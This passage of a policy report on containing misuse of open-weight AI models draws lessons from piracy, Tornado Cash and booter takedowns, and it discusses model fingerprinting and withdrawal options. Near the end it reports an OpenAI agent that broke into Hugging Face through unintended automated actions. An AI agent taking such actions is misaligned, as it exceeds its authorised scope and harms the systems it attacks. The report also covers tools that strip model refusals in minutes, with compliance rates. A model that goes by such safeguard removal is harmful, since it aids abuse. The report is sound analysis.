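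On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. This doesn't quite refute the company, since testing an app once is easier than checking every request it receives. But Hugging Face could use the test to decide which apps to remove or send for review. It would need to know how often the test wrongly flags a harmless app, because any capable image editor might fail it.

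The European Union has banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this use. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and gives Hugging Face a stronger reason to check the apps it hosts.

### Whether use fell or moved

Civitai's ban clearly led to files being moved elsewhere, but nobody appears to have measured whether it reduced the number of fake sexual images or the number of people making them. The Oxford download count was made before the ban, and no comparable count has covered Civitai, Hugging Face and the private archives since.

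The ban probably inconvenienced people who wanted a ready-made model of a particular celebrity, but it would have affected others much less. Only 3.6 percent of the requests that AI Forensics recorded involved a recognisable person, so deleting 50,000 models of known people did not affect most of the demand seen in that experiment. Someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate is unlikely to find a model of her on any site, and doesn't need one if they have an editing app.

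Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* called undressing tools "as entrenched as ever" two years after the early school cases of 2023. It described the closure of MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing fake pornography, as progress against the spread of the images, but not against the tools used to make them.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a few models accounted for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online. They included the Wan 2.x models, whose variants spread largely through a few sites such as Civitai. When Civitai acted alone, its users could move to Hugging Face, but if the sites acted together, they could make the variants much harder for casual users to get.

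### Models that no longer refuse

Developers train language models to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb. Anyone with the weights can remove that training, and thousands of people have downloaded models modified this way. Removing it used to require expertise, but free tools now let someone with an inexpensive laptop do it in minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

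| When | What someone counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| 2024 | Models labelled as "abliterated", meaning that someone edited the weights to remove refusals | About 600 |
| September 2025 | Repositories with any of a range of labels suggesting weaker safeguards | 8,608 |
| May 2026 | Models labelled as "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |

The first and last rows suggest a tenfold increase for one method. The middle figure comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a preprint that used a much wider search. Its search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed a safeguard. All three counts miss models whose uploaders used other labels and count different versions of the same model separately.

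Sokhansanj also tested a selection of models on harmful requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. The original models complied with 18.8 percent of the requests, and the modified ones with an average of 74.1 percent. In a separate pilot reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models to help with terrorist activity. The models as a group fully refused 57 percent of requests, but the two with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 percent. A model that complies may still give inaccurate help, and removing refusals can make a model perform worse.

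In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5 percent of uploaders accounted for more than 60 percent of downloads, so Hugging Face could remove much of the current supply by acting against a small number of accounts. But removing refusals is now so easy that other people could quickly replace the popular models. More than half of the modified models were in a format designed for home computers, so many users could keep and run copies without depending on any host.

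Hugging Face lists these models openly. The rules quoted by 404 Media and Hassan cover unlawful or deceptive content and non-consensual sexual content, and a language model that never refuses doesn't necessarily fall under them. Such models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers test defences with them, and the police could use one to simulate an attack. A host could more easily justify removing models trained for a plainly harmful purpose than removing all 6,000.

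Meta has reportedly acted against some modified versions of its models. In May 2026, a project that makes a popular tool for removing refusals from AI models said it had received a legal notice from a company representing Meta and had taken down all its models derived from Llama, the successor to LLaMA. The account comes from the project's own post, as reproduced in Techyon's *Meta Legal Notice Spurs Heretic Project's Recantation of Llama Model Derivatives*. Even if it is accurate, the project's models based on other companies' weights could stay up, and people could still use the tool on their own copies of Llama. The tool's developer told NPR he was working to keep it available if hosts began removing models modified in this way.

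### Downloads, use and harm

Even for models on a public site, download counts don't measure the number of users. Sokhansanj points out that a person who runs a model on a new rented computer each time may download it repeatedly, and each download counts. Hugging Face's figures also omit some repositories and anyone who uses a copy held by another company.

Because developers can't see how people use downloaded models, the evidence about misuse of models that don't refuse requests is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a criminal forum user who told someone planning scam calls about a tool for removing refusals and recommended it. Neither example shows that a model made a crime possible.

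Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which an AI system gave practical help. The count covers at least 11 AI tools and doesn't separate hosted chatbots from downloaded models, so it can't show whether removing models from Hugging Face would have prevented any of these plots or attacks.

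## Casual and determined users compared across the cases

The table gives the best evidence from each case on the claim that friction stops casual users but not determined ones. Only the piracy row has a causal estimate, from a difference-in-differences comparison. Most of the other figures are simple counts, often made by someone with a stake in the result.

| Case | What the measure acted on | Best measure of effect | Where users went | How long it lasted | Strength of evidence |
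|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS | Publishers and web pages | About 25 of 66 sites came down after letters | Mirrors and other programs | Still widely available 22 months after the first order | Count by an interested party |
| Printed-gun files | The original publisher | Publisher now screens downloads; nobody measured use | Republished copies | Publisher still screening in late 2026 | Anecdote |
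| youtube-dl and Yuzu | Code repositories; Yuzu's developers | youtube-dl's repository lost for 24 days; organised work on Yuzu's code set back about a year | Project website, forks, a rival emulator | 24 days; about a year | Anecdote |
| Pirate sites | Mostly routes to the sites | 7 to 12% more visits to paid services after 53 blocks | Paid services; other pirate sites when only one was blocked | At least three months, when the data end | Causal estimate |
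| Tornado Cash | Users, through legal risk | Weekly transactions down 72% | Other mixers, for some criminals | Use still low in mid-2025 | Independent count, no comparison group |
| Exploit code | Timing of publication | Attacks start sooner after full disclosure, but the total is similar | Attackers' own exploits | Until users install the patch | Comparison of flaws that already differed |
| Cobalt Strike | Control servers | 80% fewer servers in early 2026 than in late 2023 | Partly to Sliver | Most of the fall came in 2026 | Count by an interested party |
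| Shared hash lists | Copies at upload | 80% of the Christchurch copies that Facebook caught | Other sites, probably | One day of data | Count by an interested party |
| AI models | Copies on hosting sites | At least 50,000 models deleted from Civitai | Over 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face | About two months before journalists found the copies | Independent count of files; anecdote on use |

Each row measures something different, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. For example, the 80 percent in the Cobalt Strike row is a fall in servers over more than two years, while the 80 percent in the hash-list row is a share of one day's uploads.

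### Where the claim holds

The best support comes from a tenth case, involving a website instead of a file. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studied Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns. In late 2022, after a public campaign by one of its targets, a series of companies stopped protecting the site or carrying its traffic. It was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. Roughly 87 percent of casual users left, while half the core members stayed.

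So casual users were much more likely to leave, but half of the core members also stopped taking part. Some of them may have moved to Telegram, where part of the forum's activity went. Core members are the people most involved in a forum, but they aren't necessarily the ones who would put up with the most trouble to reach it.

Of the nine main cases, the 2012 block on The Pirate Bay fits the claim best. The heaviest users turned to other torrent sites and VPNs, while most lighter users did not.

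### Where it fails

Britain's heaviest pirates used paid services more after courts blocked more piracy sites. In the 2013 data from Danaher and colleagues, the heaviest of the ten groups went from 3.9 visits a month to 6.8, while the lightest group barely changed, from 2.0 to 2.1. The heaviest group also increased its visits to VPN sites, from 0.1 a month to 0.7. Heavy users therefore reacted strongly but not uniformly, since some apparently paid and others looked for a way around the blocks. Legal viewing also rose among heavy users in 2014.

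Tornado Cash is a different kind of exception, because most of the criminals' money went elsewhere after the sanctions, as did most of everyone else's. According to TRM Labs, the known illicit value going into the mixer fell by about 77 percent, compared with 85 percent for the total. TRM Labs says the illicit share nearly doubled, but its own figures imply that the share rose by only about half, because 23 percent of the illicit value remained, compared with 15 percent of the total. If about 30 percent of the money was illicit beforehand, as the St. Louis Fed's estimate implies, lawful use fell by roughly 88 percent.

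One reason is that a mixer's users need many other users to hide among. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed Tornado Cash on three blockchains until June 2025. The pools for the largest sums emptied first on all three, while use of the smaller pools on Ethereum declined more gradually. This could be because a loss of other users matters most for large sums, or because large lawful depositors had more to lose by breaking sanctions. The data can't separate the two explanations.

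Legal risk seems to have mattered much more than technical difficulty. Brownworth and colleagues cite research that found the sanctions delayed Tornado Cash transactions by only seconds, and few people would abandon a service over a delay that short.

The claim can also fail because casual users get through, as many did by accident with the Christchurch video.

### Where nobody measured it

For DeCSS, printed guns and emulators, no data show who gave up and who found another copy. Studies of exploit code count attacks without sorting the attackers by skill, and the Cobalt Strike figures count servers without identifying who ran them.

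At least one baseline count exists for AI models. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models on Hugging Face for making deepfakes of particular people, with a combined 77,912 downloads a month. Nearly 99 percent of those downloads were for models of women. Repeating the count after Civitai's ban would have shown how much of the demand moved to Hugging Face, but not whether the same people were downloading the models as before.

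### What makes a user determined

Whether someone persists after a restriction depends on their skill, how much they want the result and what else is available. North Korea's Lazarus hackers were skilled and strongly motivated throughout, yet they left Tornado Cash after the sanctions, much as casual users switch when access becomes harder. They returned when few large mixers were left. According to The Record, they left the money stolen from the HTX exchange untouched until 13 March 2024. Being able to wait is also an advantage, although nobody outside the group knows why they waited.

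The heaviest British pirates had a strong motive to watch films, but not necessarily to pirate them.

A block can also give people a reason to learn the skills to get around it. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, and downloads of VPNs rose. According to Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, the political scientist says that many of the new users wanted their entertainment back. Once they had a VPN, they went on to political websites the government had blocked long before. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) argues that this happens when a government suddenly blocks something people are used to having.

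Millions of people use Instagram daily, so losing it probably pushes people to find a workaround much more than losing a program they use twice a year. But the episode shows that casual and determined users are not two fixed groups. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Roberts discussed both who evades censorship and when more of the public does.

### How packaged tools help casual users

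A determined user can do the difficult work once and package the result for everyone else. Examples include a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, an exploit built into a testing toolkit, and a language model with its refusals removed. People who download these need little of the skill that went into making them.

Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working, come in an even more packaged form. Websites called booters sell them from a few dollars a month, and the customers include teenagers disrupting online school exams. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters in December 2022.

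The customers showed few signs of skill, so friction ought to stop them. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, a basic way of hiding one's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Three-quarters of visitors tried only one of the seized sites.

The operators, however, were skilled enough to recover. Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, though the returning sites had 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but only for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks, and all 11 booters it hit returned.

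So customers who couldn't have rebuilt a booter didn't need to, because an operator rebuilt it for them or a rival was still running. Many booters also depended on each other, so closing a major supplier can interrupt many sellers at once. Ten of the seized services received 97 percent of the automated requests that the researchers recorded, and many of those requests probably came from smaller booters reselling the ten services' attacks. Closing a supplier can stop a service that runs on somebody's server, but a packaged file keeps working after its maker has stopped.

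### What goes with a larger effect

Larger or longer effects tended to occur when:

- the measure closed many routes at once
- users had a legal alternative they were willing to accept
- the tool needed regular updates or a running server
- hosts and governments broadly agreed that the material was illegal
- the effort continued for years

Nine cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and each has exceptions.

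Blocking 19 or 53 sites increased legal viewing in Britain, while blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not. A Dutch study cited by Danaher and colleagues also found no lasting fall in piracy after internet providers blocked that one site. But attacks soon recovered after the FBI took about half of all working booters offline in one day. Shutting off many sites or services at once probably helps most when replacements take a long time to set up or to earn users' trust.

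Legal alternatives have a clearer effect on where people go than on whether they stop. In the study of household internet records, BitTorrent use fell without a measurable rise in paid viewing. A legal alternative may make it easier to stay away from illegal services, but most of the studies ended too soon to tell. It also has to meet the same need, and there is no lawful service for knocking an opponent's internet connection offline.

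Defenders can still act after a tool's files have spread if the tool depends on updates or servers. YouTube can break old copies of youtube-dl by changing its site, and hosting companies can switch off a Cobalt Strike server. This advantage is limited, because booter operators could buy a new web address and be back online within hours.

Broad agreement makes cooperation easier, as with the shared lists of child abuse images and the police's Cobalt Strike notices. Companies can also act together under public pressure, as they did against Kiwi Farms. Once the campaigners lost interest, however, the forum's users quickly returned, though its activity remained at about half its earlier level.

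The effects of other efforts also faded quickly. The Swedish anti-piracy law raised music sales by 36 percent, but only for about six months. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, but their apparent effect vanished soon after the campaign ended.

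Tornado Cash is the main exception. Use did not rebound when the sanctions ended in March 2025, which suggests that lifting a measure may not bring back the users it drove away. However, Cristodaro and colleagues observed only three more months, and their abstract mentions a limited recovery that their detailed results do not support. They report that balances in the pools kept falling, whereas Brownworth and colleagues found that most pools had refilled by the end of 2023. The findings may differ partly because one team compared balances with earlier peaks and the other with a long average. Both found that far fewer people used the service.

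### How much harm falls when users leave

An invented example shows how a large fall in users can produce a small fall in harm. Suppose a tool has 950 casual users and 50 determined ones. Friction stops 60 percent of the casual users, or 570 people, and 5 percent of the determined ones, or 2.5 people on average. If each determined user does *k* times as much harm as a casual user, then:

share of harm prevented = (570 + 2.5*k*) ÷ (950 + 50*k*)

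If everyone does the same harm, *k* is 1 and harm falls by about 57 percent. If each determined user does 1,000 times as much, harm falls by only about 6 percent:

(570 + 2,500) ÷ (950 + 50,000) = 3,070 ÷ 50,950 ≈ 6%

The same number of people stopped in both calculations. In the second, stopping all 950 casual users would prevent 6.8 percent of the harm. Stopping 10 percent of the determined users instead of 5, with no change among the casual users, would prevent 10.9 percent.

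Casual users may also regain access. Suppose that every six months, half of the casual users who are still stopped regain access, while the determined users who stopped stay away.

| Time after the measure | Casual users still stopped | Harm prevented if all do equal harm | Harm prevented if determined users do 1,000 times as much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 570 | 57.3% | 6.0% |
| Six months | 285 | 28.8% | 5.5% |
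| One year | 142.5 | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| After all casual users return | 0 | 0.3% | 4.9% |

If a casual user does as much harm as a determined one, most of the benefit disappears within a year. But if determined users do far more harm, the benefit hardly changes, because it was small to begin with and came mostly from the few determined users who stopped.

The same loss can happen much faster, perhaps overnight, if one determined user packages and posts an easy-to-use version. If friction then stops only 10 percent of casual users, the equal-harm reduction drops from 57 percent to about 10 percent.

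These results depend heavily on the assumption that only 5 percent of determined users stop. If users stopped at the Kiwi Farms rates instead (87 percent of casual users and half of determined ones), harm would fall by about 51 percent, even if each determined user did 1,000 times as much harm as a casual one. Those rates are probably too hopeful for a downloaded file, because a forum, unlike a file, becomes less useful to its members when others leave. The example also assumes that people who stop do no harm with another tool. If half of them switch tools and do as much harm as before, every reduction in harm given above halves.

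### The cases people remember

The best-known attempts at containment mostly failed publicly. In *Censorship is Futile*, Nabi (2014) used website rankings, search trends and YouTube statistics from Pakistan and Turkey to argue that blocking doesn't work and makes the blocked material more popular. But these cases, like DeCSS, had a visible backlash, so they can't show how often blocking backfires.

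Quiet measures may work better because people don't notice them. In a summary of Roberts's research on China, the Social Science Research Council explains that people will pay for better access when censorship is blatant, but that burying a page in search results is more effective because fewer people realise anything is missing. Danaher and colleagues mention a randomised experiment in which moving links to pirated films lower in search results caused a significant increase in legal viewing, without any website closures or court cases for people to protest. If this is typical, the famous cases make containment look weaker than it is.

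People also focus on whatever survives. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites the roughly 5,000 deepfake models that reportedly moved to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban as evidence that nobody can fully recall such files. That is true, but the models that moved were only about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted, and nobody knows what happened to most of the others.

Reports of success can be selective too. A company that sells a tool or protects a copyright has a reason to publish a large fall in misuse and withhold a small one, so adding the missing cases would not necessarily make past efforts look more successful.

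The booter seizures partly avoid this problem because researchers tracked all 48 sites on the list, including the 23 that never came back. A news report about the quick returns could easily have missed those 23. But attacks recovered within six weeks, so even a complete count of the closed sites would have overstated the seizures' effect.

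## What the record suggests for developers of open-weight models

No earlier case matches a set of model weights exactly. Every copy works as well as the original, as with DeCSS, and old copies stay useful for years, as with Yuzu. But some models are so large that few people can run them, which was not true of either program.

| Property of weights | Effect on containment |
|---|---|
| Every copy is perfect | Harder: one surviving copy can replace all the others |
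| A downloaded model works without updates | Harder: the developer can't disable it by stopping work |
| People can run it privately | Harder: investigators have no server to find |
| Any edit changes the exact hash | Harder: a simple list won't match altered copies |
| The largest files take up a lot of space | Easier: fewer people can store or share them |
| The largest models need expensive hardware | Easier, unless somebody runs one as a public service |
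| Better models keep appearing | Usually easier: people lose interest in old ones |

A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At half a byte each, a model with 7 billion parameters is 3.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs far more memory than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But one of those actors could offer the model to everyone else through a website. Investigators could then look for the website's server, as they did with Cobalt Strike.

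*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. A withdrawn model may therefore soon have better rivals, but these will draw misusers away only if they want a better model. An old model that is good enough for a particular kind of abuse can stay popular for years. Casper and colleagues include Stable Diffusion 1.x, an image model described in a 2021 paper, among those that 2025 research identified as common tools for deepfakes.

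### Recognising a model after someone has changed it

Exact hashes fail on altered weights, but researchers can compare the weights themselves. Further training usually changes most of a model's numbers only slightly. Two models that developers train separately end up with very different numbers, even if they share a design. A common way to compare them is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

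Here *a* and *b* are the corresponding weights of the two models. This invented example uses only three weights.

| Model | Weights | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | 3, −1, 2 | 1 |
| After further training | 3.1, −0.9, 2 | 0.999 |
| Trained separately | −1, 2, 3 | 0.07 |

In April 2026 Cisco released a free tool that uses this kind of comparison, as Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported. The tool first compares the models' designs, then their weights if the designs don't settle the question. It can also compare a model with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models.

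Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the tool classified 107 of the 111 correctly. The four errors involved drastic restructuring, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four, so they were presumably related pairs that the tool missed.

The test is too small to show how the tool would perform on a large host. If the tool wrongly matched 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it would still have a 57 percent chance (0.99⁵⁶) of getting all 56 in the test right. Hugging Face has more than two million models, so at that rate, checking them all against one withdrawn model could produce about 20,000 false matches. The real rate might be much lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but a host would need to know it before deleting models automatically.

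Other research tackles changes that could defeat a simple comparison:

- **Extensive retraining.** *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based fingerprints became less reliable on some heavily retrained models. Its own method stayed close to a perfect match.
- **Deliberate disguise.** Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested changes that rearrange the weights without affecting what the model does. Their score did not change, but they ran this test on GPT-2, an old and small model.
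- **Merging.** *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical test that looks for several parents instead of only the closest one.
- **Hidden weights.** If a website runs the model on its own server, investigators can see only its answers. *Stemma* (2026) looks for patterns of decisions that derivatives inherit. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model remembers the later parts of the original's training data better than the earlier parts.

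None of these methods identifies every descendant. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, so the new model can behave similarly without inheriting any weights. Thakur and Khoury designed their score to treat such a model as unrelated. LoRAs, the small add-on files behind many deepfakes, are also a problem when people share them separately, because they contain only adjustments to a model.

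Casper and colleagues note that mapping the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer withdrawing one model has an easier task, since the host need only compare each upload with that model. But a match shows only that an upload is related to the withdrawn model. A version for translating a rare language could match as closely as one for making sexual images, so the host must still examine what each version does.

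### Removing the official copy

The closest precedent for withdrawing an open-weight model is Microsoft's removal of its voice model, which other people kept available. A developer can remove a model from its official page without anyone's permission, but this affects only people who haven't downloaded the model and won't look elsewhere. Acting quickly still helps. At three million downloads a month, the rate for gpt-oss-120b, each day's delay allows about 100,000 more downloads, though many may be repeats.

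A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic disabled both worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

When a developer takes down the official copy of a model, researchers and businesses lose a trustworthy source, and some will download a stranger's copy that may contain harmful changes. The developer can leave the documentation up and publish hashes of the original files so that people can check their copies against them. The hashes would also help misusers confirm that their copies are genuine, but they would probably help honest users more.

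### Asking hosts to remove copies and derivatives

Civitai's deletion of at least 50,000 models is the closest precedent in scale, although payment processors prompted it. Removal by hosts mainly affects people who find models by browsing or searching a large site. It would have more effect if several hosts acted together.

The harm to legitimate users depends on how many derivatives the developer asks hosts to remove. According to a second paper from Cisco, some of Nvidia's Nemotron models contain weights from Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba asked hosts to delete every descendant of those Qwen models, the request would cover Nvidia's models as well as any abusive versions. A better request would target unaltered copies of the withdrawn model, versions without its safeguards and versions made for abuse. Even this would inconvenience security researchers who use unrestricted models to test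 defences.

### Changing or enforcing the licence

Meta's notices over LLaMA are the nearest precedent, but Meta had never given the public permission to share that model, whereas most leading open-weight developers have given permission for theirs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 percent of the top 500 models had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. It argues that Apache 2.0 does not allow restrictions on use. The licence's copyright permission is also irrevocable by its terms, so a developer can change the terms for the next version but cannot withdraw permission for one already released.

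*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that developers can't predict every misuse, which is a reason to write a licence that allows later changes. But stricter terms are hard to enforce. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a copyright licence may give the developer nothing to enforce.

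Companies will probably obey a new restriction on a released model to avoid legal trouble, while an anonymous abuser has little reason to. Much of the burden therefore falls on lawful businesses, which may have to replace a model they have built products on.

A licence can give a host grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited the original project's licence in a public takedown decision. The case also shows how someone could use licence terms to suppress satire or political criticism.

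### Giving hosts fingerprints

Developers could follow the example of Facebook, which shared hashes for the Christchurch video. On the day it withdraws a model, a developer could give hosts exact hashes of the model's files, then fingerprints that can recognise altered versions. This would stop people from casually reposting the model on participating hosts, but not from sharing it privately or by torrent.

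Removing only exact copies, identified by hash, would affect legitimate users very little beyond the loss of the original model. Fingerprints for derivatives carry a greater risk of wrongful removal, so a person should review each match and the uploader should be able to appeal. Preparing these fingerprints before release would save time later. None of the ten most-downloaded model families that Casper and colleagues examined had documentation mentioning a safety-related method of tracing derivatives, though some developers may have one that they haven't described.

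### Ending support and updates

Yuzu is the closest precedent, because old copies kept working after its developers stopped working on it. Ending support for a model might delay people who need help adapting it, but it would not delay anyone whose copy already works.

This option mostly hurts legitimate users. Developers sometimes release a separate program that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Anyone running the model can switch this program off, but Tse and colleagues say it still helps prevent accidental misuse and deters unsophisticated users. A developer that withdraws a model should therefore keep updating any such program, since many honest users will keep the model.

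### Releasing a safer replacement

Legal streaming services are the nearest precedent, because some people used them more when piracy became less convenient. A safer model could similarly attract people who only want to write, translate or edit photographs. They would give up little by using it if it did the job as well, though the developer would have to pay to develop it.

Someone who wants the dangerous feature has no reason to switch to a replacement without it. But a replacement can still reduce how many people come across the old model, because hosts and software makers may stop offering the old model by default.

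A more capable replacement model could also make matters worse. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when someone removes their safeguards. A developer should therefore test the replacement with its safeguards removed, as well as in the form planned for release.

### Which kinds of misuse friction could prevent

Making a model harder to find or use after release may prevent much of a harm that many people contribute to, if most of them would not go to much trouble. This may be true of making sexual images of real people. If an editing app disappears from a popular site, someone who would have used it on impulse may not download a model and learn to run it. The British piracy studies support this by analogy, but nobody has measured the effect for these images. Removing the app would not help if another free one were just as easy to find.

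If a few capable people could use a model to cause enormous harm, friction may prevent very little of it, because they can look for another copy, pay for hardware and wait. Stopping nearly all casual users would then make little difference under the earlier calculation of harm prevented.

Some safeguards that developers add before release may work better against this second kind of misuse. Casper and colleagues report that filtering entire areas of science out of the training data can make it harder to restore a model's dangerous knowledge later. Filtering does much less to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Results vary even for dangerous knowledge. Filtering was ineffective in one experiment with gpt-oss, and in another experiment, a model trained without information on biological threats could still answer questions when given a textbook or paper containing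 it.

### Whether AI assistance removes the difference in skill

An AI assistant can explain unfamiliar software and fix errors, which may be all the help a casual user needs to get a model running again after its usual app disappears. Many requests for this kind of help are innocent, so an assistant would often have no reason to refuse. Free tools already let unskilled people remove some models' refusals in minutes.

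AI systems can also carry out skilled work with little human direction. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through tens of thousands of automated actions. OpenAI's researchers had not intended this. But the agent used a closed model at a leading laboratory, so the incident does not show what a novice could do with a downloaded model.

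AI assistance probably gives casual users some of the skill that determined users have, but it can't make them willing to risk prosecution or spend thousands on hardware. Containment that depends on people not knowing how to run a model will therefore weaken first. Measures that create legal risk or cut off payments should last longer. No study appears to have tested this by comparing how easily beginners regain access to a withdrawn model with and without AI assistance.

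### Whether to rely on measures after release

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every decision before release matters more because the developer can't undo the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, widening access only after the developer has shown that doing so is safe. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI let selected security partners test the model first, then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights last. A developer that finds a problem during the earlier stages can still withdraw the model.

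Few safeguards survive once people have the weights. Casper and colleagues write that altering even the more resistant models might take only minutes and tens of dollars. For the most dangerous models, relying on measures taken before release may therefore mean not publishing the weights.

Casper and colleagues think that several imperfect measures can substantially reduce risk when developers use them together. Khawam argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Once people have a model, only post-release measures remain. The danger is that a developer might treat a takedown plan as a reason to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

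Opponents of restrictions worry that they would hamper defence and research. Ng reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, a hosted model refused to help on safety grounds. The company instead used the open model GLM 5.2 on its own computers, which also kept sensitive records in-house. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the danger government restrictions pose to innovation and liberty currently outweighs the security risks of open models. More than 270 organisations had signed an industry letter against premature limits by August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many of the companies in this debate have a commercial interest in the outcome.

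The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders need some models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence against withdrawing one particular model, because a defender could use another. Opposing a general ban also doesn't mean opposing every restriction. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which keeps its leading models closed, joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans.

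Misusers can also turn to another model, which limits how much misuse any one developer can prevent before or after release. In August 2025 OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Withholding or withdrawing one of several similar models would prevent little misuse unless the other developers did the same. The decision matters much more for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because misusers would have no equally good substitute.
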